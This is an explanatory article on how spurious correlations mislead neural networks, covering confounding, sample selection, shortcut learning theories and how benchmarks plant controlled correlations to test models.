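# How spurious correlations mislead neural networks in causal inference, and the benchmarks that test for it

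## What makes a correlation spurious

A spurious correlation is a statistical association between two quantities that does not arise from one causing the other. For example, countries that eat more chocolate per head also win more Nobel prizes per head. The likely reason is that prosperity raises both consumer spending and investment in education and science (Schölkopf and von Kügelgen, 2022, *From Statistical to Causal Learning*).

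Such associations matter in machine learning because neural networks learn from them. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, and training tunes those numbers until the function's outputs match known answers in a set of examples. The known answer is called the target, or the label when it is a category. A feature is any property of the input that the network can use, such as a colour in a photograph or a word in a review. During training, the network can come to rely on any feature that lowers its error, whatever the reason for the feature's link to the target. That link may fail when conditions change or when somebody acts on the prediction.

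### Correlation, cause and intervention

Two quantities correlate, in the broad sense, when a change in one tends to coincide with a change in the other. The relationship need not be linear. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) gives the example of Montréal, where fewer people drink their morning coffee outdoors as the temperature drops.

A causal claim describes what would happen under an intervention. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen define X as having a causal effect on Y if, for some pair of values, setting X to one gives a different distribution of Y from setting it to the other. Rain and a wet street, the example in *Error Asymmetry in Causal and Anticausal Regression* (2016), show how setting a variable differs from observing it. A wet street is good evidence of rain, but hosing the street down does not make it rain.

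A structural causal model writes this down as a list of equations, each of which states how a variable arises from its direct causes and some random noise. For the street, two equations are enough:

- Rain := weather noise
- Street := f(Rain, other noise)

The sign := marks a causal direction, so the second equation can't be reversed to explain what causes rain. An intervention replaces one equation from outside the system. Hosing the street, for example, replaces the second equation with Street := wet, usually written do(Street := wet), and leaves the first unchanged. The probability of rain is high given that the street is wet, but under do(Street := wet) it stays at its value before the intervention.

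Statisticians call any non-causal correlation spurious. For a predictor, it also matters whether the association changes when conditions change. Bell and Wang point out that the phase of the moon drives both the range of the tides and the brightness of the night, so brightness predicts tides without causing them. A model that relied on brightness might do reasonably well as long as the moon's orbit stayed the same. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) emphasize instability in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, where a correlation is spurious when we do not expect it to hold in the future as it held in the past.

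Researchers use the term more loosely than either definition allows. Bell and Wang coded 65 papers on the subject and found very few that relied on causal theory. Most judged a correlation by its relevance to the task, whether it carried over to new data, whether a human would use it, or the harm it might do. *UNMASK* (2026), a study of text classifiers, counts an attribute as spuriously correlated with a label if knowing the attribute changes the label's probability, that is, if P(Y = y | A = a) ≠ P(Y = y). A genuine cause would also meet this condition, so it identifies candidates without establishing whether the relationship is causal. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) accept that the analyst has to decide which dependencies count as spurious for a particular use.

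Some non-causal associations are accidents of a small sample and fade as data accumulate. Others persist however large the dataset grows because they come from a shared cause, selection of the sample, or the use of an effect of the target as an input. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) build their experiments on text classifiers around these three sources.

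### A shared cause

A confounder is a variable that influences two others and so makes them correlate. For example, a country's prosperity influences both how much chocolate its people eat and how many Nobel prizes they win. In medicine, the usual confounder is the severity of the illness, because doctors tend to treat the patients who need it most.

In a hypothetical example, 100 patients are severely ill and 100 are mildly ill. Doctors give a drug to 80 of the severely ill patients and 20 of the mildly ill ones.

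| | Treated | Recovered | Untreated | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 80 | 40 (50%) | 20 | 8 (40%) |
| Mild | 20 | 18 (90%) | 80 | 64 (80%) |
| All | 100 | 58 (58%) | 100 | 72 (72%) |

The drug adds 10 percentage points to the recovery rate in each group. But in the bottom row, the recovery rate is 14 points lower for treated patients than for untreated ones, because most of the treated patients were already severely ill. A predictor given only whether a patient received the drug will learn recovery rates of 58% for treated patients and 72% for untreated ones. Those are the right forecasts for the next patient in the same hospital, under the same doctors.

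If a coin flip now decides who gets the drug, on average 50 severe and 50 mild patients receive it. Of these, 25 and 45 recover, or 70%. Of the 50 severe and 50 mild patients left untreated, 20 and 40 recover, or 60%. The drug works as before; only the rule for assigning it has changed. The old predictor is now 12 points too low for the treated and 12 points too high for the untreated, so it wrongly implies that the drug reduces recovery.

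Under the doctors' own practice, 130 of the 200 patients recover. If the hospital withdrew the drug because treated patients fare worse in the first table, only 120 would recover. If it treated everyone, 140 would.

When the records include severity, the analyst can repair the estimate without a coin. The method is to take the recovery rate within each group and weight it by that group's share of all patients, in place of its share of the treated:

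P(recovery | do(drug)) = 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 90% = 70%

The same calculation for the untreated gives 60%. Statisticians call this method adjustment. It requires measuring the confounder and recognizing it as one.

### Selection of the sample

An association can also come from how examples were selected for the dataset. Veitch and colleagues describe selection as including only the examples that meet a condition that depends on both the target and some other property. Their example is a dataset restricted to films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies get that many reviews but among horror films only the excellent ones do, genre will predict the score in the dataset even if it does not among films in general.

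The standard example in machine learning is a classifier for cows and camels. Arjovsky and colleagues imagine a training set in which most cows stand on green pasture and most camels in desert. The network minimises its error by labelling green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels, so it fails on easy pictures of cows on a sandy beach.

Selection can create a spurious correlation even when no photograph is altered. Suppose there are 400 photographs, 100 for each pairing of animal (cow or camel) and background (grass or sand), so the background carries no information about the animal. A collector who prefers typical scenes keeps 90 of the cows on grass, 90 of the camels on sand, and 10 of each unusual pairing. In the resulting set of 200, 90% of the photographs with a grassy background show a cow.

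In real image collections, a spurious correlation can come partly from the world and not only from how the images were sampled. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) note in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that grazing cows usually stand on grass, so part of the association between cows and grass reflects how cows are farmed and would remain in a perfectly random sample of cows. The correlation is still spurious for a classifier meant to recognise cows, because moving a cow to a beach does not change what animal it is.

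Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, showed that a commercial image tagger recognised a cow on an alpine pasture with a score of 0.99 but did not list "cow" among its top five labels for cows by the sea. They then tested the wider problem with automatic wildlife cameras, which stay in one place and take a picture when something moves, so no photographer chooses the scene. A classifier trained on pictures from some cameras in the American Southwest mislabelled 19% of animal pictures from those cameras and 41% from cameras not used in training. Cropping each picture to the animal lowered these error rates to 8% and 20%, but slightly increased the ratio between them. Scenery outside the crop therefore cannot explain the whole gap; lighting and the animal's immediate surroundings also differ between cameras.

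### An effect of the target used as an input

The wet street is an example of the remaining route. It is usually a reliable sign of rain, but a cleaning lorry can also wet the street.

Arjovsky and colleagues give the cleanest mathematical case, a structural causal model with one cause X₁, a target Y, and one effect X₂:

- X₁ := noise with variance σ²
- Y := X₁ + noise with variance σ²
- X₂ := Y + noise with variance 1

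In this literature, an environment is a batch of data gathered under one set of conditions, such as one hospital, one country or one year. The example uses two environments, with σ² equal to 10 in one and 20 in the other. In the best linear prediction of Y from both inputs, the cause X₁ has weight 1/(σ² + 1) and the effect X₂ has weight σ²/(σ² + 1). These weights are 0.09 and 0.91 when σ² = 10, and 0.05 and 0.95 when σ² = 20.

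The lopsided weights reduce prediction error. In the environment with σ² = 10, a rule that uses X₁ alone has an average squared error of 10, and adding X₂ cuts it to 0.91. But the two-input rule's weights depend on σ², so they differ between environments, whereas the rule that uses X₁ alone has a weight of exactly 1 in both. If we intervene and set X₂ to one million, Y does not change, because X₂ never influenced it, but the two-input rule predicts a value of about 900,000. The rule based on X₁ alone is unaffected. Arjovsky and colleagues call this rule invariant because the same weight on X₁ is optimal in every environment.

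A model can still legitimately predict a cause from its effect. *Robust Learning via Cause-Effect Models* (2011) observes that handwritten digit recognition works this way, since the writer's intention to write a 7 produces the image. The pen strokes are an effect of the label, but they are a sound basis for predicting it because the way people form a 7 stays fairly stable when conditions change. The colour of their paper may not. Work on benchmarks therefore uses "causal feature" broadly, to mean any input that the benchmark's designer, or the equations that generate the data, make the legitimate basis for the prediction. A spurious feature is an input whose only link to the target is a spurious correlation.

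### Why shuffled data hide the difference

Standard training assumes that the examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is drawn separately from the same distribution. Repeated tosses of one coin are i.i.d., but if someone swaps in a bent coin halfway through, the tosses are no longer identically distributed.

Under this assumption it is reasonable to put all the data in one heap and choose the function f with the lowest average error over the n examples:

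minimise (1/n) × Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Pooled training, which the literature calls empirical risk minimisation (ERM), fits one model to examples from all sources. For example, a developer might merge cow pictures from two countries and train one classifier on all of them. The ERM formula has no term for where an example came from or why a feature is correlated with a label.

To make the assumption hold, developers commonly shuffle their data before splitting them into a training set and a test set. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of handwritten digits from the American standards institute NIST, which were collected from different writers under different conditions. The curators of MNIST, the popular version of that collection, shuffled the digits so that both sets contained a similar mix of writers, but this lost the comparison between writers.

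Shuffling together pictures from different sources can hide an unstable feature. Suppose the animal's outline, as the network detects it, agrees with the label in 85% of pictures from each of two countries, while the background agrees in 80% of pictures from one country and 90% from the other. In a merged set with equal numbers from each country, both features agree with the label 85% of the time, so the background's instability is visible only when the countries are kept separate. Separating them helps only if the association differs between them. A background that agreed in 85% of pictures in both countries would look as dependable as the outline.

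A test set split at random from the same data as the training set contains the same spurious correlations, so it can't show whether a model relies on them. Geirhos and colleagues built their 2020 account of "shortcut learning" on this point. They defined shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. They used the term to group several older ideas, including dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to do sums but was reading its questioner's body language.

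In one toy example, a small network learned to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network scored well on new pictures laid out the same way, but its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer matched shape. At least three rules would have solved the original task (shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller), and no i.i.d. test could have distinguished them.

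A shortcut can improve a model's score on an i.i.d. test, where the data come from the same distribution as the training data. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, prove a trade-off between reliance on the spurious feature and test error for the regression models they study.

### Predicting and inferring causes

Prediction estimates the likely value of Y from what we observe, while causal inference estimates what Y would be if we intervened. Hernán, Hsu and Healy (2018), in *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right*, treat these as separate tasks. A predictor needs inputs, outputs and a measure of error, and we can check its accuracy on new cases from the same population. A causal estimate from observational records also needs knowledge of how the variables influence one another, and no score computed from the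 records can confirm the estimate. They note that a previous hospital stay may help predict which heart-failure patients will die, but nobody would propose to stop admitting patients in order to save lives.

More data will not close the gap, and neither will a larger network. If the hospital with the 200 patients had never recorded severity, its files would show only that half the patients received the drug, and that 58% of those recovered against 72% of the rest. A second hospital, where all patients are alike, a coin toss decides who is treated and the drug lowers recovery by 14 points, would produce identical files. The drug's true effect is +10 points in the first hospital and −14 in the second. Sosa and Betancourt (2026), in *Statistics in the Age of AI*, prove the general result. For an estimate to converge on the truth in both hospitals, the probability that it is close to +10 must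 approach 1 in the first, and the probability that it is close to −14 must approach 1 in the second. But the data have the same distribution in both, and no estimate can be close to both numbers, so the two probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. Recording severity would help if it is the only confounder, and so would assigning the drug by coin toss in the first hospital.

Adjusting for every recorded variable is also unsafe. Hernán and colleagues use the example of smoking in pregnancy and its effect on infant deaths. Birthweight correlates with both, just as severity correlates with both treatment and recovery, but smoking itself lowers birthweight. Adjusting for birthweight produces the well-known finding that, among low-weight babies, those of smokers die less often than those of non-smokers. An algorithm that uses only associations cannot determine that it should adjust for severity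 but not birthweight.

In some settings, the distinction between prediction and causal inference disappears. Hernán and colleagues observe that the rules of the board game Go determine what follows from every move, so a program that predicts well can also work out the result of any action it might take. Doctors choosing a drug dose don't have a complete set of rules for what each dose will do.

Allocating help by risk can direct it to the wrong people, even when the risk predictions are accurate. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) contrasts giving a scarce resource to the people with the highest predicted risk with giving it to those it would help most. In the invented hospital, severe patients are at higher risk, but the drug adds 10 points for severe and mild patients alike, so risk doesn't predict benefit. If the drug instead added 5 points for severe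 patients and 15 for mild ones, a hospital that ranked patients by risk would give its limited supply to those who gained least.

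## Why a trained network uses a spurious feature

A network relies on a spurious feature mainly because this lowers the training loss. Training can favour a spurious rule even when a causal rule would fit the data equally well.

### The loss rewards it

Using a spurious feature can greatly improve prediction. In an example from Arjovsky and colleagues, X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂. With a noise variance σ² of 10, the best rule for predicting Y gives X₁ a weight of 0.09 and X₂ a weight of 0.91, because X₂ is the less noisy measure of Y.

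This two-input rule has less than a tenth of the error of the rule that uses X₁ alone, but it does worse if someone intervenes and holds X₂ at 0. It then predicts only one eleventh of X₁, and missing the rest adds 10 × (10/11)², or about 8.3, to the error of 10 from the noise in Y.

| Rule | Error when X₂ follows Y | Error when X₂ is fixed at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 × X₁ + 0.91 × X₂ | 0.91 | 18.3 |
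| X₁ alone | 10 | 10 |

Training would move the weights away from the causal rule even if they started there. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, repeatedly moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The causal rule has a weight of 1 on X₁ and 0 on X₂, and its errors are exactly the noise in Y. Since X₂ contains the same noise, raising its weight would cancel some of the error. At the causal rule, the loss falls at a rate of 20 per unit of weight added to X₂ and doesn't change with the weight on X₁, so the first step raises the weight on X₂, the spurious feature.

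Adding the second environment, where σ² is 20, barely changes the result. Training on equal amounts of data from both gives weights of 0.06 on X₁ and 0.94 on X₂, the same as a single environment with a variance of 15. With any other mix, the weight on X₂ stays between 0.91 and 0.95. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that minimising the error in the worst environment is equivalent to minimising some weighted average of the environments' errors, so it does not help either. Their method, invariant risk minimisation, instead requires one rule to be optimal in every environment.

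The pooled rule can fail without any intervention on X₂. In a new environment where σ² is 0.1, X₁ almost equals Y, and the causal rule has an error of 0.1. The pooled rule has an error of 0.88 because it still uses X₂, whose own noise has not shrunk.

Training on a larger sample would only estimate the same weights more precisely. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (Fokoué, 2026) demonstrates this with a simulation in which the target is 2U + Z plus noise. One input is a noisy copy of U, and the other is a noisy copy of Z in the training data and of −Z in the test data. A model trained on the pooled data had a test error about 18 times its training error at every sample size.

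If training gives the second input a weight of b, the prediction error contains (1 − b)Z in training and (1 + b)Z in the test. Since Z has a variance of 1, the average squared error is higher in the test by (1 + b)² − (1 − b)², which equals 4b. This expression does not include the number of examples, so the gap persists with more data. The factor of 18 depends on the noise levels in the simulation, but a gap of 4b remains for any positive b.

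In the same simulation, a causally adjusted model had a test error only 1.06 times its training error, but Fokoué had given that model Z, the common cause of the second input and the target. The comparison shows the benefit of measuring a confounder, but not how a network could find an unmeasured one.

The gain in training accuracy from using a spurious feature also grows with the strength of its correlation with the label. In another of Fokoué's simulations, a shape feature predicts a binary label with about 85% accuracy, while a colour agrees with the label in a fraction p of training examples and 1 − p of test examples. As p rose from 0.5 to 0.98, the pooled model's training accuracy climbed towards 99% and its test accuracy fell to 14%. A model restricted to shape stayed near 85% on both.

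### Data that fit opposite causal accounts

In the example above, we know which input is the cause because we wrote the equations, but we could not tell from the data alone. The two systems below have opposite causal graphs (diagrams with an arrow from each cause to its effect). All the noise is Gaussian (bell-shaped) and centred on zero, with its variance in brackets.

| | Original system | Reversed system |
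|---|---|---|
| Graph | X₁ → Y → X₂ | X₂ → Y → X₁ |
| X₁ | noise (10) | 0.5 × Y + noise (5) |
| Y | X₁ + noise (10) | 20/21 × X₂ + noise (20/21) |
| X₂ | Y + noise (1) | noise (21) |

In both systems, X₁, Y and X₂ have variances of 10, 20 and 21. The systems also have the same covariances, which measure how much two variables vary together: 10 for X₁ and Y, 10 for X₁ and X₂, and 20 for Y and X₂. When the noise is Gaussian, these six numbers determine the joint distribution, so no amount of passive observation can distinguish the two systems.

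Interventions distinguish the two systems. Setting X₂ to 21 leaves the average of Y at 0 in the original system but raises it to 20 in the reversed one. Setting X₁ to 10 raises the average of Y to 10 in the original system but has no effect in the reversed one. Yet in both systems the best predictor has weights of 0.09 on X₁ and 0.91 on X₂, and gradient descent follows the same path to it. A network trained on these data would therefore be the same whichever system produced them. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) extends this point to language models, arguing that the loss for predicting the next word gives identical gradients for learning an association and for learning the effect of an intervention.

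An analyst can choose between the two systems by adding an assumption. Suppose the original system is the true one, and a second environment raises σ² from 10 to 20. The slope from X₁ to Y stays at 1, but the reversed system's slope from X₂ to Y would have to change from 0.952 to 0.976 to fit both environments. Someone who assumes that causal slopes stay fixed across environments would then choose the original system. Non-Gaussian noise can also reveal the causal direction, if the equations are linear and there are no hidden common causes. Both methods rely on assumptions that are not part of the predictive loss.

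### Hidden confounders and pooled sources

Having many sources does not help pooled training if a hidden confounder is more common in some sources than in others. Suppose two hospitals of equal size use the drug from the earlier example, which adds 10 percentage points to every patient's chance of recovery, and neither records severity. In the first hospital, 20% of patients are severely ill, and in the second, 80% are. Doctors in both give the drug to 80% of severely ill patients and 20% of mildly ill ones.

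| | Treated patients who recover | Untreated patients who recover |
|---|---|---|
| First hospital | 70% | 78% |
| Second hospital | 52% | 60% |
| Pooled records | 58% | 72% |

A model trained on both hospitals' pooled records predicts that 58% of treated patients will recover. That is 12 points too low for the first hospital and about 6 points too high for the second. More records in the same proportions would not change the prediction. In a third hospital with the same treatment practice, it would be right only if half of the patients were severely ill.

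Labelling each record with its hospital would correct the forecasts, since the model could learn a separate rate for each, but it would not reveal the drug's effect. In both hospitals, the recovery rate is about 8 percentage points lower for treated patients than for untreated ones, because doctors choose the sicker patients for treatment.

The argument matters for large networks because developers train them on data pooled from many sources, usually without source labels, and people then use the results to make decisions. Those decisions can change how common the hidden confounder is among the cases the network processes next. The argument assumes that the inputs carry too little information for the network to infer the confounder, and that either the mix of sources or the behaviour linking the confounder to the inputs will differ between training and use.

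One reply is that a large network can infer the hidden variable. A patient's other prescriptions and the wording of the doctor's notes may reveal how ill the patient was, even if no field in the record says "severe". Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, give a mathematical form for a model that infers its environment e from the input x:

p(y | x) = Σ p(y | x, e) × p(e | x)

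The sum runs over the environments. The model estimates how likely each environment is, given the input, and uses these probabilities as weights to average the environments' predictions. If the input contains no information about the environment, p(e | x) is the share of the training data that comes from environment e, and the formula reduces to the pooled rule.

This reply depends on the clues existing and keeping their meaning after training. A model that recognises the first hospital by the layout of its forms has no such clue in a third hospital. Recognising the hospital would also leave the misleading 8-point gap in place, whereas inferring each patient's severity could remove it. Hidden variables are also sometimes found through experiments rather than passive observation. Gregor Mendel chose which pea plants to cross and used the results to infer hereditary factors that he could not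 see.

Another reply appeals to simplicity. A few causal mechanisms may account for most of the many correlations in a large dataset. A network that represents those mechanisms might need less capacity than one that stores every correlation separately, so training could favour the causal account. The network could keep the remaining correlations as less certain clues. Language models can also learn causal relations more directly, because text often states that one thing causes another. The simplicity argument depends on the causal account being the one that needs the least capacity to fit the data, and on training finding it.

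Marty and colleagues make the appeal to simplicity precise by measuring cost in bits. The total cost of a rule is the number of bits needed to describe it, plus the bits it wastes on each example compared with the best possible predictor, multiplied by the number of examples. Consider three rules with invented costs:

| Rule | Bits to describe it | Bits wasted per example |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious feature only | 100 | 0.20 |
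| Causal feature only | 1,000 | 0.05 |
| All features, with the environment inferred | 10,000 | 0 |

The spurious rule uses the fewest total bits up to 6,000 examples, the point at which the causal rule's lower waste has offset its 900 extra bits. The causal rule then uses the fewest up to 180,000 examples, after which the rule that infers the environment does. Under this theory, more data first removes reliance on a crude shortcut and later introduces reliance on a subtle one. The first transition occurs only if the causal feature predicts better than the spurious one. In the example with X₁ and X₂ it predicts worse, so more data cannot cause that transition.

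Marty and colleagues tested the theory on a variant of Colored MNIST, a dataset of coloured handwritten digits, in which networks had to classify digits as below or above 5. Each image also had a colour and a small watermark from a set of patterns specific to its environment. In one experiment, networks relied on colour when the training set was small and on the digit's shape when it was larger. In another, they relied on shape at intermediate training-set sizes, then switched to the watermarks once there were enough examples to learn the patterns. Across the configurations tested, the predicted and observed training-set sizes at which networks switched features had a correlation of 0.976.

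These results support part of each position. Networks do infer environments, and they use a simpler causal rule at first, but with enough data they rely on the fragile clues instead. The test covers less than the debate does, because the causal feature was visible in every image, whereas the argument about hidden confounders concerns variables missing from the input. The experiment also measured a rule's complexity by how many examples a network needed to learn it. It therefore shows that how easily a network learns each feature on its own predicts which one it will use when they appear together. It doesn't establish that causal accounts are generally the simple ones.

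### Which feature the weights fit first

Sometimes two features each predict the training labels perfectly, so the loss does not determine which one a model uses. Gradient descent still favours one if the features differ in scale. For example, a linear model might predict a label y, which is +1 or −1, from two inputs, x₁ = y and x₂ = 0.1 × y. In a photo of an animal, x₁ might represent a bright background and x₂ the animal's faint outline.

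Both weights start at zero. The first training step changes each weight in proportion to the size of its input, so the background's weight moves to some value c and the outline's moves to 0.1 × c. To make a prediction, the model multiplies each weight by its input, so the background contributes c to the score and the outline contributes 0.1 × 0.1 × c, or 1% as much.

Later steps preserve this ratio because every example changes the two weights in the same proportion. When the model's score reaches exactly y, the weights are 0.990 for the background and 0.099 for the outline. If the background then flips while the outline stays the same, the score changes from 1 to −0.98 and the model gives the wrong answer. Weights of 0 for the background and 10 for the outline would have fitted the training data equally well and still given the right answer after the flip, but gradient descent from zero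 never reaches them.

When the spurious feature is imperfect, its reliability matters as well as its scale. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) analyses a linear model with a causal feature of strength β_c and a spurious one of strength β_s that agrees with the label in a proportion α of examples. The shortcut dominates early learning when

β_s × (2α − 1) > β_c

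In the first training step, the average update to each feature's weight depends on how strong the feature is and how often it agrees with the label. If the spurious feature agrees with the label in 95% of examples, its weight grows faster than the causal feature's when it is only slightly more than 1.1 times as strong. If the two features are equally strong, the causal feature's weight grows faster as long as the spurious feature disagrees with the label in some examples.

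In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) traced reliance on shortcuts to simplicity bias, the tendency of trained networks to settle on the simplest function that fits the data. In this sense, a feature that separates two classes with one threshold is simpler than one that needs several. If the simpler feature is spurious, the bias leads the network to use it as a shortcut.

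Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2021) used the name gradient starvation for a related effect, in which learning one feature reduces the pressure to learn another. The logistic loss, which is the standard loss for classification, scales each example's push on the weights by the probability that the model assigns to the wrong answer. This probability is 0.5 before training. Suppose that the background agrees with the label in 95% of pictures and that a model learns to rely on it alone, with 95% confidence. The probability of the wrong answer is then 0.05 for the typical pictures and 0.95 for the exceptions, which averages 0.095. The pressure to learn the animal's outline has therefore fallen to about a fifth of its initial strength. If only 0.5% of pictures are exceptions and the model's confidence is 99.5%, the pressure falls to 2%.

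Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2021), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, asked why a classifier would use a spurious feature when the causal feature is sufficient on its own. They identified two properties of the training data, which they called skews. Geometric skew arises because a classifier usually needs larger weights to separate more examples. If the spurious feature is a picture's background, the classifier can use it to separate the typical pictures with small weights, then add only the weight needed to separate the few exceptions. The solution with the smallest weights therefore uses the background.

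Statistical skew has to do with how long training runs. Copying every typical picture ten times would not move the boundary that best separates the classes, since the copies lie on the same points, but it would shift the average weight update toward using the background. Gradient descent corrects this early bias so slowly that much of it can remain when training stops.

The geometric explanation relies on the max-margin classifier, the rule whose boundary leaves the widest gap to the nearest training examples. Equivalently, it has the smallest weights that score every example at least 1 on the correct side. When a linear model can separate its training examples, gradient descent on the logistic loss gradually turns the model's weights towards the direction of the max-margin weights. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) shows that the max-margin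 classifier is biased towards the directions in which the inputs vary most. Whitening removes this bias by rescaling the inputs so that they vary equally in every direction. It would not help in the case with scales of 1 and 0.1, however, because both inputs are multiples of the same label and so vary along a single line. Whitening can separate the two features only if the data contain some exceptions to this pattern.

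### Theories from 2026

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) argues that the max-margin tendency is only part of the explanation. The analysis uses the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which measures how much a training step on one example changes the network's output on another. The kernel's eigenfunctions are patterns of output that the network learns independently of one another, and it learns those with larger eigenvalues faster.

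Lim and colleagues derive the eigenvalues exactly for a linear network and clustered data. In the simplest version, the average inputs of the clusters are at right angles to one another, and each cluster's eigenvalue is the variance within clusters plus the cluster's share of the data times the squared length of its average input. Suppose typical pictures make up 90% of a dataset and exceptions 10%, with average inputs of length 1 and a variance within clusters of 0.1. The eigenvalues are then 1.0 and 0.2, so the network learns the pattern of the typical pictures five times as fast.

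The imbalance remains after training. With a squared-error loss and average inputs of length 1, the final weight on each pattern is the cluster's share divided by its eigenvalue, which is 0.9 for the typical pictures and 0.5 for the exceptions. If the variance within the groups were 0.001, the weights would be 0.999 and 0.990, and the imbalance would almost disappear. In this account, a lasting shortcut requires both unequal group sizes and spread within the groups.

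Lim and colleagues also examine a known remedy that penalises large outputs to keep the network from maximising its margin. They prove that, as the penalty grows, the decision boundary approaches the one that squared error produces. That boundary still tilts towards the larger clusters, so controlling the margin can leave the shortcut in place.

To test the theory beyond linear networks, they measured how closely different labellings matched the kernel's leading patterns in ResNet-18, a standard image network. They used Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures in which the background usually matches the type of bird, and CelebA, a set of celebrity faces. In both, a "shortcut label" matched the leading patterns better than the true label did. However, they chose the shortcut labels by inspecting the network's test predictions, so some agreement was likely from the outset. They also note that a longer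 average input raises a pattern's eigenvalue but can lower its final weight, so the feature a network learns fastest does not always have the most influence at the end.

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses a two-layer network trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small random batch of examples. Each example is a list of d values, all +1 or −1. The label is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the first two values, +1 if they differ and −1 if they match. Neither value is informative on its own, so the network must combine them to learn the rule. The third value agrees with the label except in a small proportion λ of examples, and the remaining values are random.

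The analysis divides training into two main phases. In the first, the weights for the shortcut and for the XOR rule both grow exponentially, but the shortcut has a head start because a single value already predicts the label. The push towards the XOR rule is smaller than the push towards the shortcut by a factor of about √d. In the second phase, the network classifies typical examples confidently, so they contribute less to further learning. This mechanism, which underlies gradient starvation, suppresses the XOR rule almost completely.

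LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that accuracy then approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut agrees with the label and 0% on the exceptions, even with enough data for the same network to learn XOR if the shortcut were absent. The proof covers only nearly perfect shortcuts, since λ must shrink faster than 1/log(d) as the number of inputs, d, grows.

With more exceptions the outcome changes. In simulations with 100 inputs and a large enough λ, some neurons began to learn the XOR rule around step 500, and the network eventually classified both groups correctly. It kept a separate set of neurons for the shortcut. A simplified calculation for a single neuron gives the growth rate of the XOR weight as

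2λ(1 − λ) × log((1 − λ)/λ)

The rate is 0.40 when 10% of examples are exceptions and 0.09 when 1% are, so recovery becomes more than four times slower. *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning* (Truong and Truong, 2026) reports a similar dependence in photographs. Truong and Truong added coloured borders to CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. When the border matched the class in half of the training pictures, accuracy on pictures without borders was 78%. Accuracy was 58.5% when the border matched in 95% of the training pictures, and 10%, no better than chance, when it always matched.

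The training algorithm also affects which feature a network uses, though the theories disagree about how. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) concludes that computing each step from the whole dataset favours shortcuts, while the randomness of small batches favours the causal feature. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that a shortcut can dominate under SGD with random batches. The two results may be compatible, because LaBonte and Muthukumar's XOR proof requires very large batches, which contain little randomness, and covers a limited training period. The game-theoretic result concerns which features are stable under continuing randomness, and it assumes that separate parts of the network specialise in separate features.

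Learning features more evenly can help or hurt, depending on how prominent the spurious feature is. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares SGD with Muon, a training algorithm that learns different features at more similar speeds, on handwritten digits with a spurious pixel. When the pixel was faint, SGD did better because it mainly learned the digit, which was the dominant feature. When the pixel was bright, SGD mainly learned the pixel, and Muon did better by learning both.

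Truong and Truong offer a theory of when a network will abandon a shortcut, based on the size of its weights. Weight decay, a common addition to training, shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. They argue that shortcut solutions need larger weights than solutions based on the real structure of the data, so weight decay should eventually drive the network from one to the other. The predicted delay is proportional to

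log(V_shortcut / V_structured) / decay rate

where V is the sum of the squared weights in each solution. If the shortcut's V is ten times larger and decay removes 0.01% of V per step, the transition should take about 23,000 steps.

The theory depends on the doubtful assumption that shortcuts have the larger weights. When the background has a scale of 1 and the outline a scale of 0.1, the rule based mostly on the background has weights of total length about 1, while the outline alone would need a weight of 10. Weight decay would therefore reinforce the shortcut. The paper is also inconsistent, because it defines shortcuts as having the larger weights but assumes they have the smaller ones when explaining why networks reach them first.

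The experiments give the theory mixed support. The theory predicts an improvement under intermediate decay, but the small network that Truong and Truong used for most of their tests did not show it. When borders matched the class in 95% of training pictures, its accuracy on pictures without borders was 58–69% under weak decay and 55–58% under intermediate decay. A ResNet-18 did improve as predicted, with an accuracy of 74% under weak decay, 78% under intermediate decay and 75% under strong decay. The predicted relationship between the strength of the decay and the length of the delay did not appear. On Waterbirds, accuracy for the worst-performing combination of bird and background stayed between 7% and 9% at every level of decay.

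## How a planted correlation is built into a dataset

To test whether a network relies on a spurious feature, researchers need to know what that feature is and how strongly it correlates with the label. They rarely know this for ordinary datasets, because nobody recorded why each background or word came to accompany each label. Researchers therefore plant a correlation by choosing a feature that is irrelevant to the task and pairing it with the label at a known rate.

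### The recipe

The steps are much the same for images, sounds and the simulated worlds in which researchers test agents:

1. Choose the causal feature and decide how often it will disagree with the label.
2. Choose the spurious feature, such as a colour or a background.
3. Set how often the spurious feature agrees with the label in training.
4. Change that rate from one training environment to the next, and leave the causal feature's rate alone.
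5. Break or reverse the link in the test data.
6. Add controls that show what a model could have scored without the spurious feature.

Because of the noise in step 1, a network can lower its error on the training distribution by using a spurious feature that is wrong less often than the causal one, however much data it has. Without the noise, a network with enough data could reach zero error from the causal feature alone.

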